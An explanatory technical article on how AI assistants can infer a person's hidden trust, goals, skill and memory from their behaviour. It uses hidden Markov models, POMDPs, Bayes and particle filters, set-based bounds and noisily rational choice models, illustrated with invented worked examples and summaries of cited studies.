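# Inferring a person's hidden cognitive state from behaviour in human-AI assistance

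## What is the assistant estimating, and from what evidence?

An AI assistant can record what a person does, but it has to infer what the person wants, knows, can do and trusts. Researchers in several fields treat these properties as unknown quantities. The assistant assigns a probability to each possible value and updates the probabilities as the person acts.

Suppose someone is adding up a household budget in a spreadsheet, and the total leaves out one row (this example and its numbers below are invented). The assistant correctly suggests including the row, and the person clicks "Dismiss". Perhaps they don't trust the assistant because it got something wrong last week. Perhaps they are sure of their total and barely looked at the suggestion. They may have left the row out on purpose because an employer will refund that expense, in which case the suggestion was correct for a total of every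 row but not for the total they wanted. Or they meant to click "Accept" and missed. The click is the same in all four cases, but a useful response would be, respectively, to explain the suggestion, point to the missing row, drop the matter, or offer the suggestion again.

Speech can also be ambiguous evidence of a person's cognitive state. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a car that nears roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The reply may express confidence in the car, willingness to cooperate, or actual readiness to take the wheel.

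### The parts of the model

A *hidden state* is a property of the person that the assistant cannot observe directly, such as a goal, a skill level or a degree of trust. One state can bundle several of these together. The *observation model* gives the probability of each observable action, given the hidden state and the situation. For the budget it might look like this:

| Hidden state of the person | Accept | Dismiss |
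|---|---|---|
| Wants the full total, trusts the assistant, unsure of own sum | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Wants the full total, distrusts the assistant, unsure of own sum | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Wants the full total, trusts the assistant, sure of own sum | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Wants the total without that row | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Each row of the table adds up to 1. The 0.95 at the bottom right is the probability of a dismissal if the person wants the row left out. To work out the probability that they want the row left out given a dismissal, the assistant also needs to know how likely each state was beforehand. The slip has no row in the table because a missed click is not a lasting property of the person. It is included in the probabilities instead, and accounts for most of the 0.05 in the table's first row.

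A person's behaviour can depend as much on the situation as on their hidden state. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) uses a task in which a robot arm clears a table and a person may step in before it lifts an object. The team loses nothing if the robot drops a sealed water bottle and nine points if it breaks the wine glass. The researchers therefore expected even a distrustful person to let the robot take the bottle. Letting it take the glass is better evidence of trust than letting it take the bottle, which reveals little.

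The *transition model* gives the probability that the hidden state changes from one step to the next, given what happened. For example, a bad suggestion may lower trust, and practice may raise skill. The assistant's *belief* is its probability distribution over the person's hidden states. It might assign 50% to the state in the second row of the table and spread the rest over the others.

An assistant may also need to estimate what a person thinks about the world, called "the person's own belief" here to distinguish it from the assistant's belief. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone who looks for a misplaced phone in apparently irrelevant places because a decayed memory has left them with a wrong idea of where it is. The search looks irrational from outside but makes sense given the person's own belief.

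### From watching to acting

Suppose at first that the assistant only watches. Write zₜ for the hidden state at step t and aₜ for the person's action, and leave the situation out of the notation. The probability of three steps is then

P(z₁, a₁, z₂, a₂, z₃, a₃) = P(z₁) P(a₁ | z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁) P(a₂ | z₂) × P(z₃ | z₂) P(a₃ | z₃).

The formula starts with the probability of the first state and, at each step, multiplies by the probability of moving to the next state and the probability of the person's action. This is a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unseen state changes step by step and each observation depends only on the current state.

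The smallest useful example is Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a model used in tutoring software that Corbett and Anderson published in 1994. It has two hidden states (the student has mastered a skill or has not) and two observations (a right answer or a wrong one). Its observation model has only two parameters, as *StanBKT* (2026) sets out. The slip probability is the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery, and the guess probability is the chance of a right answer without it. In the transition model, a student can move from unlearned to learned but never back, because the classical version has no forgetting, as *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) notes.

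The formula assumes that the next state and the action each depend only on the present state. Both assumptions look doubtful for people, since someone still annoyed about last week's error seems to violate them. The usual fix is to include the lasting effects of past events in the state. Chen and colleagues do this explicitly by treating trust as a compact approximation of the whole history between person and robot.

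Once the assistant acts, the model must include the assistant's possible moves and specify which outcomes are good. The result is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by six items: states, actions, a transition function, a reward function, observations and an observation function. Two of these terms are easy to confuse here, because the person's actions are the POMDP's "observations". Its "actions" are the assistant's moves, such as suggesting, asking or keeping quiet. The reward might be a point for a correct budget, minus a small penalty for each interruption.

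The POMDP's state usually has a visible part as well as a hidden one. *NOPA* (2023), a paper on a home assistant, splits it into the state of the world, which both parties see, and the goal of the one being helped, which the helper must infer. Similarly, the spreadsheet would be visible and the reason for the missing row would be hidden.

The assistant's own moves can affect both the person's action aₜ and how their hidden state zₜ changes. With uₜ for the assistant's move and xₜ for the rest of the situation, the observation model becomes P(aₜ | zₜ, xₜ, uₜ) and the transition model becomes P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, xₜ, uₜ, aₜ). For example, asking "Did you leave this row out on purpose?" brings in information and also takes up the person's attention. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that there is no distinction in a POMDP between actions that change the world and actions that gain information, because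 in general every action does both. Feng applies this point to drivers, who may glance at a blocked lane spontaneously or after a prompt. The two glances support different conclusions about what the driver has understood, even though the gaze lands in the same spot.

The assistant's belief is a full probability distribution over the person's possible states, rather than only its best guess, because the probabilities can affect which action is best. Suppose the assistant believes there is a 55% chance that the missing row is a mistake and a 45% chance that it is deliberate. A short question may well be better than either correcting the total or staying silent, but an assistant that kept only the likelier state would see no reason to ask. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a properly computed belief as a sufficient statistic, meaning that the log of past actions and observations holds no further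 information about the current state. This is guaranteed only within the model, so if the model is wrong about people, the log may still contain information that the belief has lost.

### States that last and states that don't

Memory capacity is a fixed trait for the length of a task. Zhu and colleagues represent it as an unknown constant, separate from the contents of the person's memory, which can change at every step and change the person's belief too. Their method estimates the capacity and tracks these changes at the same time. Skill and trust mostly change gradually, while a person's current goal or workload can change within a minute.

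These differences determine how long a piece of evidence stays useful. Suppose trust has a 1% chance of changing at each step and the current goal has a 20% chance (again, invented figures). The chance that trust stays the same for fifty steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The chance that the goal stays the same for even ten steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An action from fifty steps ago is therefore still useful evidence about trust, but very little evidence about the person's current goal.

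Confusing a person's remembered preferences with their current state can be dangerous. A car may correctly remember that its driver likes assertive driving, but, as Feng points out, this does not establish that the driver is paying attention or able to take over now.

### Trust and reliance, capability and self-confidence

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the observable act of accepting or using help. They link the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step, as when an operator trusts a machine and means to use it but does the job by hand because there is no time to engage it,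 or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may also have to rely on a system they do not trust highly.

Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on explainable AI, contrasts two experiments meant to measure trust, one by counting how often people followed the machine's prediction and the other by questionnaire. It argues that the count measures reliance, and that attitudes and behaviour are related probabilistically, with workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also playing a part. In the present framework, trust is part of the hidden state, reliance is one of the actions, and the observation model describes the probabilistic relationship between them.

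Reliance is inappropriate when a person accepts incorrect advice (over-reliance) or rejects correct advice (under-reliance). By that definition, the dismissed budget suggestion counts as under-reliance whichever explanation is true, so the label doesn't explain why the person dismissed it. Raees and Papangelis list several possible causes of under-reliance, including people's sense that they can decide without advice and a general aversion to algorithms. Acceptance is also ambiguous, because someone who had already reached the same answer can agree with the assistant without relying on it.

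Capability and self-confidence can also differ, but here both are hidden. Capability is how likely the person is to get the task right unaided, and self-confidence is how likely they think they are to do so. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) explains inappropriate reliance by how well confidence matches correctness, for both the human and the AI. A confident budget-maker may not look at the assistant's suggestion at all, even when their own total is likely to be wrong. If the assistant took confident refusals as a sign of skill, it would offer less help to people who are sure but wrong, and it could keep doing so for a long time unless it also saw whether their answers were right.

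### Where the approach came from

One source is user modelling, which tries to make software adapt to its user. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013) reviews Microsoft Research's work on inferring a software user's changing goals from their actions and queries, with a persistent profile to track their expertise. Prototypes from the project were the basis for the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which comes from tutoring systems, has much the same structure but infers a student's knowledge instead of a user's goal.

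In human-robot interaction, the unknown was typically the person's goal. Many systems picked the most likely goal and blended the user's commands with the robot's plan for reaching it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) instead treats the choice of assistance as a POMDP, which lets the robot take the person's future actions into account. It also describes an earlier model by Fern and Tadepalli, close to the spreadsheet case, in which an assistant suggests actions and the user accepts or rejects them. Even in that model, choosing the best suggestions is PSPACE-complete, so there is no known fast general solution.

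Assistance games made the person a player in the model. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot share a single reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, so the robot has to serve a goal it does not know. The robot is also not supposed to adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should help them get coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

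The paper proves that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving one POMDP with a hidden state for each combination of world state and value of θ, so 100 world states and 5 possible goals give 500 hidden states. It also follows that the robot can act optimally using only the current world state and its belief about θ. In the original game θ stays fixed, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets it change from round to round.

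Earlier hidden-goal models treated the human as part of the environment, behaving according to a given rule. In an assistance game, the human is a decision-maker with a reason to teach, and may accept a smaller reward now to show the robot more about their goal. This makes the observation model harder to write down, because the probability of an action depends on what the person expects the robot to infer from it.

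### Three problems

The assistant has to update its belief about the person's cognitive state after each action they take, accounting for both the action and the chance that the state has changed since the last one. The rule for this update is the Bayes filter.

The assistant also needs the right observation model. If the table above gave distrustful people a 10% chance of dismissing a suggestion when the true figure was 60%, the assistant could calculate correctly and still reach a wrong belief.

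The remaining problem is whether the assistant can use behaviour to tell the states apart at all. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who build one of two block shapes, where only the person knows which. The first block is the same for both shapes, so seeing it placed doesn't change the robot's belief about the shape. A later block can help the robot tell which shape it is. But if distrustful people dismissed each kind of suggestion as often as overconfident people did, and the assistant saw nothing else of them, no number of dismissals would change the relative odds it assigns to distrust and overconfidence.

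## How does the estimate change with each action?

The Bayes filter updates the assistant's belief in two steps. First, the assistant predicts how the person's state may have changed since their last action. When the person acts again, the assistant gives more weight to the states that made this action likely and less to the others.

### The two steps with numbers

Write bₜ(z) for the probability that the assistant gives to state z after the person's first t actions. The person could have reached the next state z′ from several earlier states, so the prediction adds up all the routes:

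pₜ₊₁(z′) = Σ P(z′ | z) bₜ(z), summed over every state z.

Each term is the chance that the person was in z times the chance of moving from z to z′.

When the person takes action aₜ₊₁, Bayes' rule turns the prediction into the new belief:

bₜ₊₁(z′) = P(aₜ₊₁ | z′) pₜ₊₁(z′) / Σ P(aₜ₊₁ | z) pₜ₊₁(z).

The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is also the probability the assistant would have given to this action just before seeing it, which is useful later for comparing models of the person.

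Suppose that a person accepts advice with probability 0.8 if their trust is high and 0.3 if it is low, and that the assistant starts at 50% for high trust (all the numbers in this example are invented). The person rejects a piece of advice. A rejection has a probability of 0.2 under high trust and 0.7 under low trust, so the probability of high trust falls to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 0.22.

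The advice then proves right, and the person sees this. Suppose that after such an event high trust persists with probability 0.95 and low trust becomes high with probability 0.2. The prediction is

0.22 × 0.95 + 0.78 × 0.2 ≈ 0.37.

Next, the person accepts some advice, and the probability of high trust becomes

0.37 × 0.8 / (0.37 × 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

The estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.37 without any action by the person. The rise comes entirely from the transition model, so if correct advice does not restore this person's trust, the assistant now overestimates it.

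If the assistant skipped the prediction step, the acceptance would raise its estimate of high trust only from 0.22 to 0.43, so it would still consider low trust more likely. This mistake is easy to make. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), which attaches a Bayes filter to a language-model agent, reports that an earlier version of its algorithm omitted the prediction step by accident. Omitting it makes the belief wrong whenever the state can change.

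The order of events matters too. If the person had accepted first, then seen the advice proved right, then rejected the next piece of advice, the probability of high trust would have ended at 0.46 instead of 0.61. The more recent action counts for more because the state has had less time to change since then. If the state never changed, both orders would give 0.43.

The prediction step also makes the starting guess less important. With these numbers, the prediction after correct advice is 0.2 plus 0.75 times the old belief, so each prediction would shrink the gap between two assistants with different starting beliefs by a quarter. After eight predictions, ignoring the reweighting, a tenth of the original gap would remain.

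### Particle filters

With two hidden states, an update takes a few multiplications. With K states, each prediction can take K² multiplications, and K grows quickly when a state combines several properties. Ten properties with five levels each give about 9.8 million states, and about 95 trillion pairs of old and new states. If the properties vary continuously, the sums become integrals, and exact solutions exist only in a few special cases, such as linear models with Gaussian noise (Crisan and Míguez, 2013, *Nested particle filters for online parameter estimation in discrete-time state-space Markov models*).

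A particle filter approximates the belief with a sample of guesses, called particles, each of which is one complete hypothesis about the person's state. The simplest version is the bootstrap filter, which Gordon, Salmond and Smith published in 1993. It draws the first particles from the starting belief and then repeats three operations:

1. Move each particle by drawing its next state from the transition model.
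2. Weight each particle by the probability of the person's new action in that state.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, with replacement, so that a particle with twice the weight has twice the chance of selection at each draw. This is called resampling.

In the trust example, an assistant might start with 1,000 particles, 500 of them in the high-trust state. After the rejection, resampling leaves about 222 in that state, give or take about 13. Moving the particles raises the number to about 367, and resampling after the acceptance raises it to about 607. Divided by 1,000, these counts approximate the exact probabilities of 0.22, 0.37 and 0.61. The typical error is proportional to 1/√N for N particles, so halving it takes four times as many particles.

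*Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (2025) cites an example in which the number of particles must grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions to keep a particle filter's likelihood estimates equally stable. In the same example, the ensemble Kalman filter, which shifts its samples towards each observation instead of reweighting them, needs only linear growth.

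### Tracking a fixed trait and a changing state together

*The Extended Parameter Filter* (2013) explains why a particle filter fails to track a fixed trait alongside a changing state when each particle simply holds a value for both. The filter draws the trait values once, at the start, and never changes them. Each round of resampling loses some of these values, until every particle has the same one, which is probably wrong. The problem is common, and *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (Kantas, Doucet and colleagues, 2014) reviews methods for dealing with it.

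One simple remedy is to add a little random noise to the trait values after each resampling, so new values keep appearing. But this treats a fixed trait as though it drifted. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) points out that the noise can build up until the filter substantially overstates the uncertainty about the trait.

A nested particle filter uses two levels instead. The outer level holds candidate values of the trait, and each candidate has its own inner particle filter for the changing state. After each action, each inner filter estimates how probable that action was if its candidate value were correct. The outer level uses this probability, which is the denominator of the Bayes filter, to reweight the candidates.

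If the assistant in the trust example does not know how quickly the person regains trust, a single acceptance can change its estimates of both that speed and the person's current trust. Under a "slow" candidate, correct advice turns low trust into high trust with probability 0.2, as before. Under a "fast" candidate, the probability is 0.6. The first rejection is equally likely under both candidates, but the later acceptance has a probability of 0.48 under the slow one and 0.64 under the fast one. If the candidates were equally likely at the start, the fast one now has a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.48), or about 0.57. The probability of high trust is 0.61 under the slow candidate and 0.85 under the fast one, and the weighted average is about 0.74.

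Crisan and Míguez also move the candidates slightly at random at each step, but they keep the moves small enough to reuse the old value's inner particles for the new one, so the amount of computation per step stays constant. A similar method, SMC², must rerun an inner filter from the beginning of the record for each new candidate, so its total computation grows with the square of the record's length. Crisan and Míguez proved that, with N candidates and M inner particles for each, the error of their method shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√M. The proof requires that a small change in the trait change the state estimate only slightly. In a test on a simple chaotic system, their method gave accurate estimates over a record of about 40,000 steps, which was too long for SMC² to be practical.

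An older variant keeps the same candidates throughout. This works if they cover the plausible values well, but if the evidence points to a region with few candidates, the filter cannot add more there.

The upper level can also track something that changes slowly. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot car that repeatedly merges into a lane alongside the same human driver. The outer particles represent the driver's belief about how assertive or defensive the robot is. The inner particles represent the driver's current strategy, which weighs progress against safety. A driver who thinks the robot will give way tends to drive more aggressively.

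The driver's belief affects their actions only through the strategy, so the actions are indirect evidence of that belief. The filter therefore also uses the gap between the cars and their closing speed to estimate what the driver has learned from the robot's behaviour, but only when the cars are close enough for the driver and the robot to be negotiating over the lane. Mun and colleagues also blend old and new weights in the inner layer, so that a few particles don't get most of the weight too early. This makes the filter more stable, but its estimate no longer exactly matches the Bayes filter's belief, even with unlimited particles.

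### Inferring how fast someone forgets

Zhu and colleagues apply a nested filter to a simulated user with a faulty memory. The fixed trait is a decay rate θ between 0 and 1, and the changing state is what the user currently remembers.

The task is a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. The user starts in a hallway and sees only the 3-by-3 patch of squares around them. A room at the bottom holds an object, such as a ball. The top has two end points, and only the one with the matching object gives a reward, which is larger the sooner the user gets there. The best plan is to look at the object, remember it and go to the matching end point.

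At every step, each stored sighting of the object turns into a blank with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. If the user looks on three successive steps instead, the chance that at least one sighting remains three steps after the last look is about 37%.

The user works out their belief about the object from everything they still remember, rather than just updating their previous belief with the latest observation, because forgetting an old sighting also removes its effect on the belief. They then choose an action, favouring those with the highest expected reward given that belief.

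The simulated users also plan around their forgetfulness, because the researchers trained a separate policy for each of eleven decay rates. A user with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the correct end. At θ = 0.4, the user stays for extra looks, and at θ = 0.7 they go back to check after forgetting. At θ = 1 looking is pointless, so the user skips the room and guesses. The filter can infer the decay rate from these differences.

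The filter starts each update with a weighted set of candidate decay rates. Each candidate has its own weighted set of possible memories. Algorithm 1 in the paper then does the following (the lines missing from the table are comments and ends of loops):

| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | Go through every candidate rate and every possible memory under it |
| 4 | Draw an updated memory by adding the latest observation and letting stored sightings decay at the candidate rate |
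| 5 | Work out the user's own belief from that memory |
| 6 | Find the probability that a user with this rate and this belief would take the observed action |
| 10 | Multiply the memory's weight by that probability |
| 11 | Multiply the candidate's weight by the sum of its memories' new weights, then rescale the candidates' weights to add up to 1 |
| 12 | Rescale the memories' weights within each candidate to add up to 1 |
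| 13 | Return the updated candidates and memories |

Line 11 compares the candidate decay rates. For each candidate, the memories' weights added up to 1 before the update, so their new sum is the average probability of the observed action under that decay rate. The slow and fast candidates in the trust example gained or lost weight this way.

The algorithm as printed never resamples or moves the candidates. This doesn't harm the decay rate estimates in the experiment, because the eleven candidates include every value that a simulated user can have. The memory estimates are more at risk, because over a long record most of their weights could fall towards zero, leaving only a few useful particles.

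Exact inference would have to cover every possible corrupted memory, and the computation required would grow like |S|ᵗ t! after t steps, where |S| is the number of maze states. With only ten states, |S|ᵗ t! is about 12 million after five steps and about 36 quadrillion after ten. The nested filter's computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, memories per candidate, maze states and steps so far. It depends on the number of steps because line 5 goes back over the whole memory each time.

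To test the filter, the researchers simulated users with decay rates from 0.0 to 1.0 in increments of 0.1, using five random seeds. The filter began with equal probabilities on the same eleven rates. After 100 steps, the mean of the assistant's belief about θ differed from the true rate by 0.0087 on average, with a standard error of 0.0035. Compared with the error after the first step, the error was 90% smaller by step 45 and 95% smaller by step 78. Most of the improvement came within the first 20 to 30 steps, or about two to three attempts at the maze.

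These figures describe inference under very favourable conditions. The researchers generated all the users from the same model that the filter used for inference, including its memory process and trained policies. Because the true rate was always one of the eleven candidates, the tiny error means the filter usually ended up almost certain of the right one. It does not mean the filter can measure a decay rate to two decimal places, since a user with a rate of 0.43 would probably come out as 0.4. No human took part, so the experiment does not show whether people forget in this way. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and say the memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

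Even under these conditions, the filter had some trouble telling users apart. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the assistant's belief was at first concentrated on 0.4 and 0.6, because users with these rates often act alike. Later actions distinguished the two, but only because these rates sometimes lead to different behaviour, which is not true of every pair of human states.

The filter's speed also depends on how randomly the users act, which the paper describes inconsistently. In the main text, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(τQ), where Q is the action's expected value. The paper calls τ an inverse temperature, so a larger τ should make users more consistent. The appendix calls τ a temperature and says that a high value makes actions more random, which fits the usual formula exp(Q/τ). If two actions differ in value by 1, the main experiment's setting of τ = 3 makes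 the better one about 20 times as likely as the other under the first formula, but about 1.4 times as likely under the second.

The appendix's results are easier to explain if a higher τ means more random behaviour, as it does in the appendix's interpretation. The filter learned more slowly and ended with larger errors at τ = 10 than at 1, 3 or 5, and the researchers' explanation that random behaviour reveals less about memory makes sense. But readers cannot tell from τ = 3 alone how random the users in the main experiment were.

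In a further simulation, an assistant learned by reinforcement learning how to help a user based on the user's inferred belief. It could see the whole maze, including the goal, but not the user's memory or decay rate. It could stay silent with no penalty, remind the user of an earlier sighting for a small penalty, or suggest a move for a larger one. It rarely intervened for users with decay rates up to 0.3, and it gave many more hints of both kinds between 0.4 and 0.8. From 0.9 upwards it relied more on suggested moves, since these users would forget a reminder almost at once. The hints tended to come near the end of an attempt, just before the user had to choose a direction.

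The users' reactions were also simulated, using convenient assumptions. Users always believed a reminder, and they followed a suggested move whenever they were sufficiently unsure what to do. The simulation did not include distrust of the assistant. The paper reports which kinds of help the assistant chose and when, but not how much more often users reached the goal because of that help.

### Bounds instead of probabilities

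A Bayes filter requires a probability for each size of error, such as how likely a driver is to overstate their trust by 5 points and how likely they are to overstate it by 20. With less than an hour of data on one driver, these probabilities may be little more than guesses. Set-based estimation requires only limits on how large the errors can be. It returns every state compatible with the observations and those limits, but doesn't rank the states by likelihood.

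Suppose a driver's trust is between 0.50 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 (these numbers are invented). In the model, the next value is 0.9 times the current one plus 0.05, with an error of at most 0.05 either way, so trust must now be between 0.45 and 0.73. The driver switches on the automation, which in this model requires trust of at least 0.60, so the range shrinks to 0.60–0.73. The driver then reports a trust of 0.75. Such reports are off by at most 0.10, so trust must be at least 0.65, and the range shrinks to 0.65–0.73. A report of 0.90 would have required trust of at least 0.80, which is outside the range, so something in the model would have to be wrong.

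*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) uses this approach to estimate drivers' trust, perceived risk and workload. Twenty people drove a simulated car that could steer itself under supervision. For each driver, the researchers used data on whether the automation was on at each second and when the car was passing through roadworks, along with occasional self-reports. They fitted a separate model to each driver from the earlier part of the drive and tested it on the rest. They left out two drivers who crashed, and three who gave the method nothing to learn from because they never switched the automation on or off during the earlier part.

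An estimate counted as consistent if it overlapped with the range implied by the driver's next self-report. For 11 of the 14 drivers in the results table, estimates were consistent at least 75% of the time. Each driver probably gave only a handful of reports in the test, since the percentages include values such as 75 and 66.67. The size of the estimated set also matters, because a very large set overlaps with almost anything. One driver's estimates were always consistent and covered only 0.4% of the possible states on average. Another's were also always consistent but covered 38%, so they revealed much less about the driver.

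The researchers also used the estimates to predict whether drivers would have the automation on up to 60 seconds later. They scored the predictions by the chance that a moment with the automation on received a higher predicted probability than a moment with it off, so guessing would score 0.5. At 60 seconds, the set-based method averaged 0.82 and a particle filter averaged 0.76. At 15 seconds, the set-based method averaged 0.74 and the particle filter 0.72, although the particle filter had a slightly higher median.

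This is weak evidence that bounds are generally better than probabilities. The sample was small, and scores varied widely between drivers. The particle filter also treated each error limit as the standard deviation of a normal distribution, so about a third of its simulated errors would have exceeded that limit. A filter with better-chosen noise might have done better. Even the set-based method needed probabilities to make predictions, and it got them by treating every state in a box around the set as equally likely.

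The method does have an advantage when the model is wrong. If no state fits the observations, the estimated set is empty, and Jeevanandam and Jain refit the driver's model at the next self-report. A Bayes filter's probabilities always add up to 1, even if every state explains the person's behaviour badly, so the assistant would have to check separately whether the denominator was staying unusually low to notice the problem.

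Bounds are preferable when there is too little data to estimate error probabilities but enough to set credible limits, and when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, a car might hand over control only if the driver could cope in every state that has not been ruled out. But this guarantee depends on the limits being correct. Jeevanandam and Jain's limits hold only if the fitting data contain every kind of behaviour the driver will show, an assumption they call unrealistic.

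Probabilities are more useful when the assistant has to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely large harm, or when behaviour makes some states less likely without ruling them out. In the trust example at the start of this section, people with either level of trust sometimes accept advice and sometimes reject it. A set-based method would keep both states in its set after any number of actions, whereas the Bayes filter's estimate moved from 0.50 to 0.61 after two.

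## How do actions reveal what a person wants, knows and can do?

The Bayes filter needs the probability of each action under each hidden state. The trust example used made-up probabilities. An assistant could estimate them by recording how often people with each goal take each action, but it would need new recordings for every new situation. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) avoids this by assuming that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals. The probabilities then follow from the goal and the layout of the situation, even if nobody has been in that situation before.

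### The noisily rational model

Write Q(a, s, g) for the value of action a in situation s to a person with goal g, including the action's later consequences. For someone walking to a door, it might be minus the number of steps left after the action. In the noisily rational model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with this value:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(a, s, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′, s, g)), summed over every available action a′.

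The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more reliably. With only two actions, whose values differ by 1, the person chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^−β), which is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3.

The same action can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on β. In an invented example, a person is steering a robot arm towards either a cup on the left or a plate on the right, and moving towards the object they want is worth 1 more than moving towards the other. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for each goal. If the person pushes the joystick left, the probability of the cup rises to 0.73 if β is 1 and to 0.95 if β is 3. After three pushes to the left and one to the right, it is 0.88 if β is 1 and 0.998 if β is 3. An assistant that assumes β = 3 for a person whose true value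 is 1 will therefore be far too confident after a few movements. If both objects are straight ahead, a forward push serves both goals equally well, so it reveals nothing about which object the person wants, whatever the value of β.

The exponential form also makes serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, in which the person takes the best action with probability q and otherwise picks at random from all the actions, including the best one. For three actions with invented values of 0, −1 and −10, the noisily rational model with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003, while the simpler rule with q = 0.6 gives 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13.

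The two models assign the same probability to the best action but treat disastrous actions differently. If someone takes the action worth −10 under a goal, the noisily rational model almost rules that goal out, while the simpler rule treats the action as an ordinary slip. The simpler rule is probably better for missed clicks, since a finger lands on the wrong button regardless of the consequences. The noisily rational model is more plausible for errors of judgement, because people notice large differences in value more easily than small ones.

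Lin and colleagues also separate irrationality in choosing a subtask from irrationality in carrying it out, since a person may do one well and the other badly. When the person finishes a subtask, the assistant simulates which one they would reach next and mixes that prediction with a random choice among those that remain. If the simulation gives the nearest of four remaining subtasks a probability of 0.8, and the person's rationality in choosing subtasks is 0.5, the mixed probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53. All these models assume the form of the person's mistakes, but researchers disagree about whether behaviour alone can separate goals from mistakes.

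### Goals in shared control

In shared control, a person and a robot steer the same machine, and the robot has to infer the person's goal. Most of these systems start with a fixed list of goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that revises the list as the person steers a robot arm with a joystick. The system is a particle filter in which each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven" or "clean the plate".

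A language model suggests goals the person might have next, given a description of the scene and the goals already completed or rejected. The system runs several of these calls in parallel and merges suggestions that differ only in wording. It stops collecting suggestions once the estimated chance that the next one will repeat an earlier one reaches 95%. This estimate is 1 minus the share of suggestions that have appeared only once, so the system would stop at 40 suggestions if two of them had appeared only once. It then drops the goals suggested only once and weights the others by how often the model suggested them.

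These starting weights depend on the language model's estimate of which goals are plausible in the scene. A properly fitted transition model would require data on how often people switch from one goal to another in such a kitchen, which nobody has measured. An unusual goal is likely to be missing from the list, because the language model proposes such a goal at most once.

As the person moves the joystick, the system works out how the robot would move to help with each goal and compares the directions. The observation model is

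P(joystick input | situation, goal) ∝ exp(β (sim + 1)),

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two movements: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. (The added 1 raises every goal's weight by the same factor, so it has no effect once the weights are rescaled.) With β = 1, a movement straight along the path for one goal and at right angles to the path for another multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7. The robot starts to help when one goal's weight passes 0.8, and even then its own movement makes up only a tenth of the combined command.

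If the person's goal isn't on the list, this kind of filter could still give a listed goal a weight of 0.9 merely because it is the least bad explanation. Fu and colleagues therefore have the robot select no goal and return full control to the person when their movement points away from the path for every listed goal, with each cosine below 0. The language model is then told that none of its suggestions fitted, and it proposes new ones. Fu and colleagues also cap every weight at 0.95, so that another listed goal can regain weight quickly if the person changes their mind.

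The check catches only some missing goals. If the person wants an unlisted mug beside a listed sponge, their movement will closely match the path to the sponge, and the robot will help them towards the wrong object. The damage is limited because the robot has only a small share of control and the person can easily override it.

Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks. They spent less time moving the joystick than with direct control, but their success rates and total times were similar. Eleven preferred the new system. It also had a higher success rate and a lower total time than two other assistance systems on tasks for which the researchers had given it relevant skills in advance. On tasks without that preparation, users of the new system reached a 100% success rate by their third attempt, compared with about 67% for one of the other two. But people repeated those tasks only with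 the new system, so some of that gain may come from practice.

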